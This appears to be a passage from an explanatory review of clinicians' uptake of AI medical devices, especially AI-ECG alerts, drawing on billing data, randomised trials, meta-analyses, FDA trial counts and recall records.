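Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, followed a different group of insured adults from 2018 to 2023. Annual use rose from 335 services to 6,939, which is hard to reconcile with a general refusal to use AI. But only 8,272 of about 16 million people, or about one in 1,900, received any of these services over the six years. Coronary blood-flow analysis made up 75% of the 14,133 services. The other services, including AI-ECG to detect weak pumping of the heart, totaled 3,558.

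Billing data omit much of the use of AI devices. Kaustav Shah, a physician who studies how health systems adopt technology, told Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that many AI devices have no billable code, which makes their day-to-day use difficult to track. Zhang and colleagues say their data may omit software built into a scanner or installed in a hospital's own systems. A hospital that buys a yearly licence for triage software and runs it on every scan may never bill an insurer for it. Billing data can also omit research use. The five health systems that ran Viz.ai's algorithm analysed nearly 146,000 ECGs, about ten times the number of AI services of all kinds in Zhang's data.

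### Payment, workflow and explanation

The four most-billed uses differ in price and in what the doctor receives. The table's Medicare prices are national rates, and the others are median rates one insurer negotiated in California and New York.

| Use and example product | Claims to June 2023 | Code in use since | Price | What the doctor receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary blood flow (HeartFlow) | 67,306 | 2018 | $930, Medicare | 3D model of the arteries and a blood-flow calculation |
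| Diabetic eye disease (LumineticsCore) | 15,097 | 2021 | $45, Medicare | A diagnosis |
| Coronary plaque (Cleerly) | 4,459 | 2021 | $372, negotiated | Plaque and the shape of the arteries |
| Liver disease (LiverMultiScan) | 2,428 | 2021 | $693, negotiated | Measurements of liver tissue |

The products that clinics used heavily were not consistently better at explaining their results than the others. The eye software gives only a diagnosis, and Medicare's price for it includes nothing for a physician's work because the software reaches the diagnosis by itself. Yet clinics billed for it far more often than for the plaque and liver products, which give doctors findings they can compare with the scan. One of the products with no claims measures bone density from X-rays, an output that is easy to understand.

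The top two products had a national Medicare rate and the next two did not. With only four products this could be coincidence, and HeartFlow's code had a three-year head start. The size of the fee does not distinguish the top two from the others, since the liver analysis cost about fifteen times as much as the eye test. Payment also has to cover costs, and researchers have argued that clinics using the eye software may lose money on every patient.

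Workflow probably affects adoption too. The coronary software analyses a CT scan, so the patient does not need another test, and the eye software lets a clinic decide whom to refer without waiting for a specialist to read the photographs. Poor lighting and slow internet connections have hampered eye screening with AI, which reduces that advantage. Claims data cannot show whether a clinic bought a product because of its trials.

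Marketing may also influence use. Bergman, Patel and Shah (2025), in *Characterizing industry payments for FDA-approved AI medical devices*, found that manufacturers gave 46,315 US clinicians $59.3 million related to AI devices between 2017 and 2023, an average of about $1,280 each. Nearly all recipients accepted food or drink. HeartFlow, whose product dominates the claims, paid $2.6 million, more than a fifth of the AI-related money given to cardiologists. Payments were more likely at large, urban teaching hospitals, which also tend to use more AI. Bergman and colleagues do not know whether the money increased use or went to clinicians who were already keen to use the devices.

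Medicare now pays separately for AI-ECG. Hodson (2026), citing an announcement by a company that sells access to such software, reports a national rate of about $136 per assessment in hospital outpatient departments for 2026. Hospitals can therefore earn money from ECGs they would have recorded anyway. If use stays low over the next few years, lack of payment will be a weaker explanation. The claims studies end in 2023, so they cannot show any effect of the 2026 rate.

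### How often clinicians act on an alert

Trials give better evidence of reliance than bills do. The best known is EAGLE, the Mayo Clinic trial whose participants described their experience in interviews. According to *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams to receive an AI model's results or to work as usual. The model checked ECGs from 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure for a low ejection fraction, meaning that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out too small a share of its blood with each beat.

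Within 90 days, clinicians had diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients in the alert group and 1.6% in the control group. The model flagged about 6% of patients. Of these, 19.5% received the diagnosis in the alert group and 14.5% in the control group, where clinicians did not see the flag.

In the alert group, 49.6% of flagged patients had the heart ultrasound that the alert suggested, compared with 38.1% of flagged patients in the control group, who had one for other reasons. The alert therefore added about 11.5 scans per 100 flagged patients, changing the decision for fewer than one in five of the 62 who would otherwise not have had one.

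The extra scans yielded 5 more diagnoses per 100 flagged patients. About 43% of these scans led to a diagnosis, compared with 38% of the scans that control clinicians ordered unprompted. Both percentages are rough and assume that every diagnosis came from a scan, but they suggest that clinicians who disregarded alerts did not order some useful scans.

Clinicians varied widely in how often they followed the AI tool's recommendations. Mayo Clinic's *High adopters of AI-enabled screening tool* describes an analysis of 165 clinicians in the alert group. Those who followed the recommendations most often were twice as likely to diagnose a low ejection fraction as those who followed them least. Age, gender, years of experience and number of patients made no significant difference to adoption, but high adopters tended to have less experience with medically complex patients. All the clinicians used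 the same opaque model, so its opacity could explain the variation only if some minded it much more than others, and the interviews showed no sign of that.

Many refusals had a medical reason. Barry and colleagues quote a clinician who dismissed an alert about a patient with end-stage liver failure, and others thought cancer treatment should come before a heart scan. Clinicians also lacked guidance on whether to repeat a scan. The full report in the health record included a short description of the algorithm and a telephone number for questions, but clinicians rarely opened it after reading the email alert, and some could not remember where to find it. The description did not explain individual results, but clinicians who hesitated mainly because they wanted to know more about the algorithm would presumably have looked at it.

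### The same question in hospital wards

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trial with 13,631 inpatients at a Taiwanese hospital. The trial randomised patients rather than doctors, using medical record numbers. Doctors who were not cardiologists saw an on-screen warning when the model flagged a patient in the alert group. Within 30 days, these doctors had found a low ejection fraction in 1.5% of the alert group and 1.1% of the control group.

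Doctors in the alert group scanned 231 of 629 flagged patients (37%), compared with 248 of 583 (43%) in the control group, where doctors received no warning. But 34% of the scans in the alert group found the condition, compared with 20% in the control group. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the warning made doctors more selective. The warning only marked patients as high-risk, so doctors could not have used it to choose among the 629. Cardiologists may have chosen whom to scan, since doctors consulted one for 29% of flagged patients in the alert group and 24% in the control group. This remains a guess, because the team looked at consultations only after seeing the results.

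Two features of the trial limit its value as evidence about resistance. The researchers excluded doctors who refused consent, so the strongest sceptics never saw an alert. They also changed the main outcome from a severely low ejection fraction within 90 days to a less severe reduction within 30 days, and did not update the public registry until October 2024, well after the last ECGs.

In both trials, doctors could not reliably check the alert against the tracing. If that were the main obstacle, they should respond much better to alerts for atrial fibrillation, which they can check. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled ECGs for Atrial Fibrillation Identification and Enhanced Oral Anticoagulant Adoption* (2025) reports a trial of such alerts at two Taiwanese hospitals, with 233 non-cardiologist doctors and 17,817 patients. The model detected previously undiagnosed atrial fibrillation in 275 patients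 in the alert group and 245 in the control group, all of them at risk of stroke. For many of them, the appropriate treatment would be an anticoagulant, which prevents clots.

| Alert | Response | With alert | Without alert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak heart pump, primary care (EAGLE) | Ultrasound scan | 49.6% | 38.1% | +11.5 points |
| Weak heart pump, inpatients (Tsai and colleagues) | Ultrasound scan | 36.7% | 42.5% | −5.8 points |
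| Atrial fibrillation, emergency patients and inpatients | Anticoagulant | 23.3% | 12.0% | +11.3 points |

The atrial fibrillation alert changed doctors' behavior about as much as EAGLE's did, and more than three quarters of the patients still did not receive an anticoagulant. Evidently, being able to verify a finding did not guarantee that doctors would act on it. The comparison is loose, because anticoagulants can cause serious bleeding and doctors need a stronger reason to prescribe one than to order a harmless scan. Some of the refusals were probably right.

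### A tool that doctors stopped picking up

In the American and Taiwanese trials, the software ran on ECGs that clinics had recorded anyway, but the British TRICORDER trial tested a device that doctors had to remember to use. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 96 general practices to receive AI stethoscopes and 109 to continue as usual. The device recorded 15 seconds of heart sounds and a single-lead ECG, and its three algorithms gave yes-or-no answers for a weakly pumping heart, atrial fibrillation and valve disease.

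After a year, the practices with stethoscopes had not diagnosed more heart failure than those without (rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The 972 users had recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each, in practices with more than 700,000 registered patients, which was probably too few to change the overall rate.

Kelshiker blamed practical obstacles for the decline in use at some practices. According to Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, the device added steps to an appointment and did not connect well with electronic records. This explanation involves neither opacity nor security. False alarms may also have discouraged people, since Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reports that two thirds of the patients whom the device flagged for heart failure did not have it.

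Patients whom doctors examined with the device were nearly twice as likely to receive a new diagnosis of heart failure as patients examined without it. Doctors presumably used it when they already suspected a heart problem, and those patients would have had more diagnoses anyway, so the comparison does not show that the device doubled detection.

### Whether patients live longer

A diagnosis helps only if it leads to better care. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports the strongest result, from another Taiwanese trial involving 39 doctors and 15,965 hospital patients. The software used an ECG to predict each patient's risk of death and warned the doctor when the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death per 140 patients. The hazard ratio,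 which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99, so the true benefit could be very small.

Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, who received more intensive care if their doctors had seen the warning. In this group, deaths from heart disease fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, but there were few deaths, so the estimate is very imprecise. The researchers have not established exactly how the alerts reduced mortality.

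In the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023), Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the trial, praised its randomised design but suggested that the benefit might come from the extra time clinicians spent with patients rather than from the predictions. A trial could test this by sending some warnings about randomly chosen patients, though few ethics committees would favour doing so. Either explanation is relevant to clinician resistance, because doctors gave more care in response to a warning about the risk of death that they could not confirm on the tracing and that did not by itself tell them what to treat.

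Other trials have not found a similar benefit. In the inpatient trial by Tsai and colleagues, 4.3% of patients died within 30 days with alerts and 4.5% without. The atrial fibrillation alerts did not significantly reduce strokes or deaths. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither of the low-ejection-fraction trials, EAGLE and the inpatient trial, was designed to show later benefits to patients, such as better survival.

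### Pooled results and unfinished trials

Two recent reviews appear to disagree about whether AI-ECG improves detection. *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined EAGLE, the Taiwanese inpatient trial and a Nigerian trial in pregnant and recently pregnant women. AI-ECG raised the number of new diagnoses by 36% (confidence interval 12% to 64%). Clinicians had to screen about 204 people to find one extra case. At Medicare's rate of $136, each extra diagnosis would cost about $27,700, excluding ultrasound scans.

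In *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (August 2026), a review of 31 trials, Ong, Johnson and Leeson put the increase in heart failure detection at 22%, with a range from a 30% fall to a 114% rise. The pooled trials gave very inconsistent results. The review's roughly 1.69 million patients almost certainly include the 1.55 million in TRICORDER. If so, much of the inconsistency is between results for software that runs automatically and results for a device that doctors seldom used.

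In the more favourable review, Ahmed and colleagues describe the certainty of their main result as high in the text but rate it low in their table, partly because clinicians knew which group they were in. They also give EAGLE's positive predictive value as about 19.5% among patients who had a scan, but that figure is the share of all flagged patients who received a diagnosis. Among those scanned, the share would be nearer 39%, similar to the 34% in the Taiwanese trial.

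Two further trials of AI-ECG for low ejection fraction, AIM ECG-AI and ELEGANT, had no reported results by September 2026. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* describes two more studies, HEART-AI and DAISEA-ECG. HEART-AI will test whether software doubles the rate at which doctors diagnose structural heart disease within 90 days. DAISEA-ECG began recruiting in primary care in September 2025. Its clinicians open the software through a button in the health record, which should avoid the stray emails that annoyed EAGLE's participants.

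### Most cleared devices have no such trials

AI-ECG is unusually well tested. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* counts 11 prospective clinical trials in this field alone. Lunde (2026) searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025:

| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
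| Trial results posted | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

These counts are probably somewhat low, because a company may test an algorithm under one name and sell it under another. But even if they were ten times too low, about 98% of devices would still not have been tested for their effect on patient outcomes. Lunde also found peer-reviewed publications for only 12 devices, whereas an earlier search found related research for 272 of 691. The gap is too wide to reflect a real change, and the smaller number presumably covers only publications from the registered trials.

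Early studies of programs that mark suspicious areas on mammograms reported up to 20% better detection, but after the FDA approved such products in the early 2000s, researchers found no tangible benefit to women. It is therefore reasonable for a hospital to decline to buy an AI device, interpretable or not, until someone has shown that it improves patient outcomes. London defends opaque models that have passed trials, which most products on the market have not yet done.

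### Recalls and injuries

The FDA had cleared 691 AI devices by July 2023. By November 2024, its databases held 489 adverse-event reports about 36 of them, of which 458 were for malfunctions, 30 for injuries and one for a death. Companies had recalled 40 of the devices a total of 113 times, including 27 recalls of a single device.

Software problems caused 85 of the recalls, but most of these problems were ordinary faults, such as miscalculating doses, flipping images or opening another patient's scan. Other recalls involved poor batteries and a scanner loud enough to damage hearing, because many "AI devices" are large machines that contain some AI. The recall closest to a diagnostic failure involved a product whose low sensitivity had delayed diagnosis and treatment. None of the published examples mentions an adversarial input or an output that nobody could explain. Published adverse-event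 totals are grouped by severity, not cause, so they could not reveal either problem.

The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. Reporting to the FDA's database is known to be incomplete, and cases that diagnostic software missed seldom come to light. When a patient becomes breathless two years after an all-clear, few doctors will think of the old ECG, let alone report the miss. A missed case is also not obviously a malfunction, because a product with a sensitivity of 70% misses three in ten cases even when it works as its label states.

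A successful attack would be even harder to recognise, because it would look like an ordinary mistake. Opacity creates a different difficulty, because it is seldom the direct cause of an injury. A wrong diagnosis harms the patient, and opacity may have stopped the doctor from noticing the mistake or an investigator from finding its source. Even Ribeiro and colleagues could not explain all the errors of the network they had built, and an incident report from a busy hospital would contain far less information than they had.

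Nobody knows how often clinicians used these devices, so the reports also can't establish whether thirty injuries is a high or low rate. Among devices cleared before 2021, 7.1% had at least one adverse-event report, compared with 2.0% of later ones. Newer devices may be safer, or they may have fewer reports because they have been in use for less time.

### Why these records cannot isolate opacity

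Products that explain their results differ in many other ways from those that do not. HeartFlow's software has a different purpose, price, billing history and sales force from an AI-ECG product, and any of these could account for the difference in use. Adjusting for them statistically would require many products that were similar except in whether they explained their results, and only 16 uses of AI had billing codes. The adoption figures would also look the same if opacity deterred a tenth of buyers while generous payment attracted twice as many.

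The trials randomly assigned alerts, so they measure what an alert adds to ordinary care, but they do not compare alerts with and without explanations. EAGLE therefore cannot show whether giving a reason with each flag would have led clinicians to scan 60% of flagged patients instead of 50%, or made no difference.

Answering that would take a trial in which every clinician received alerts from the same model but only some received explanations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of flagged patients who get scans, researchers would need about 1,560 flagged patients in each group, and more if they assigned whole clinics to each group instead of individual patients. EAGLE had about 1,360 flagged patients in both groups combined. At EAGLE's rate of flagging, the trial would need ECGs from roughly 52,000 people. The five health systems using Viz.ai's algorithm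 have already analysed more recordings than that.
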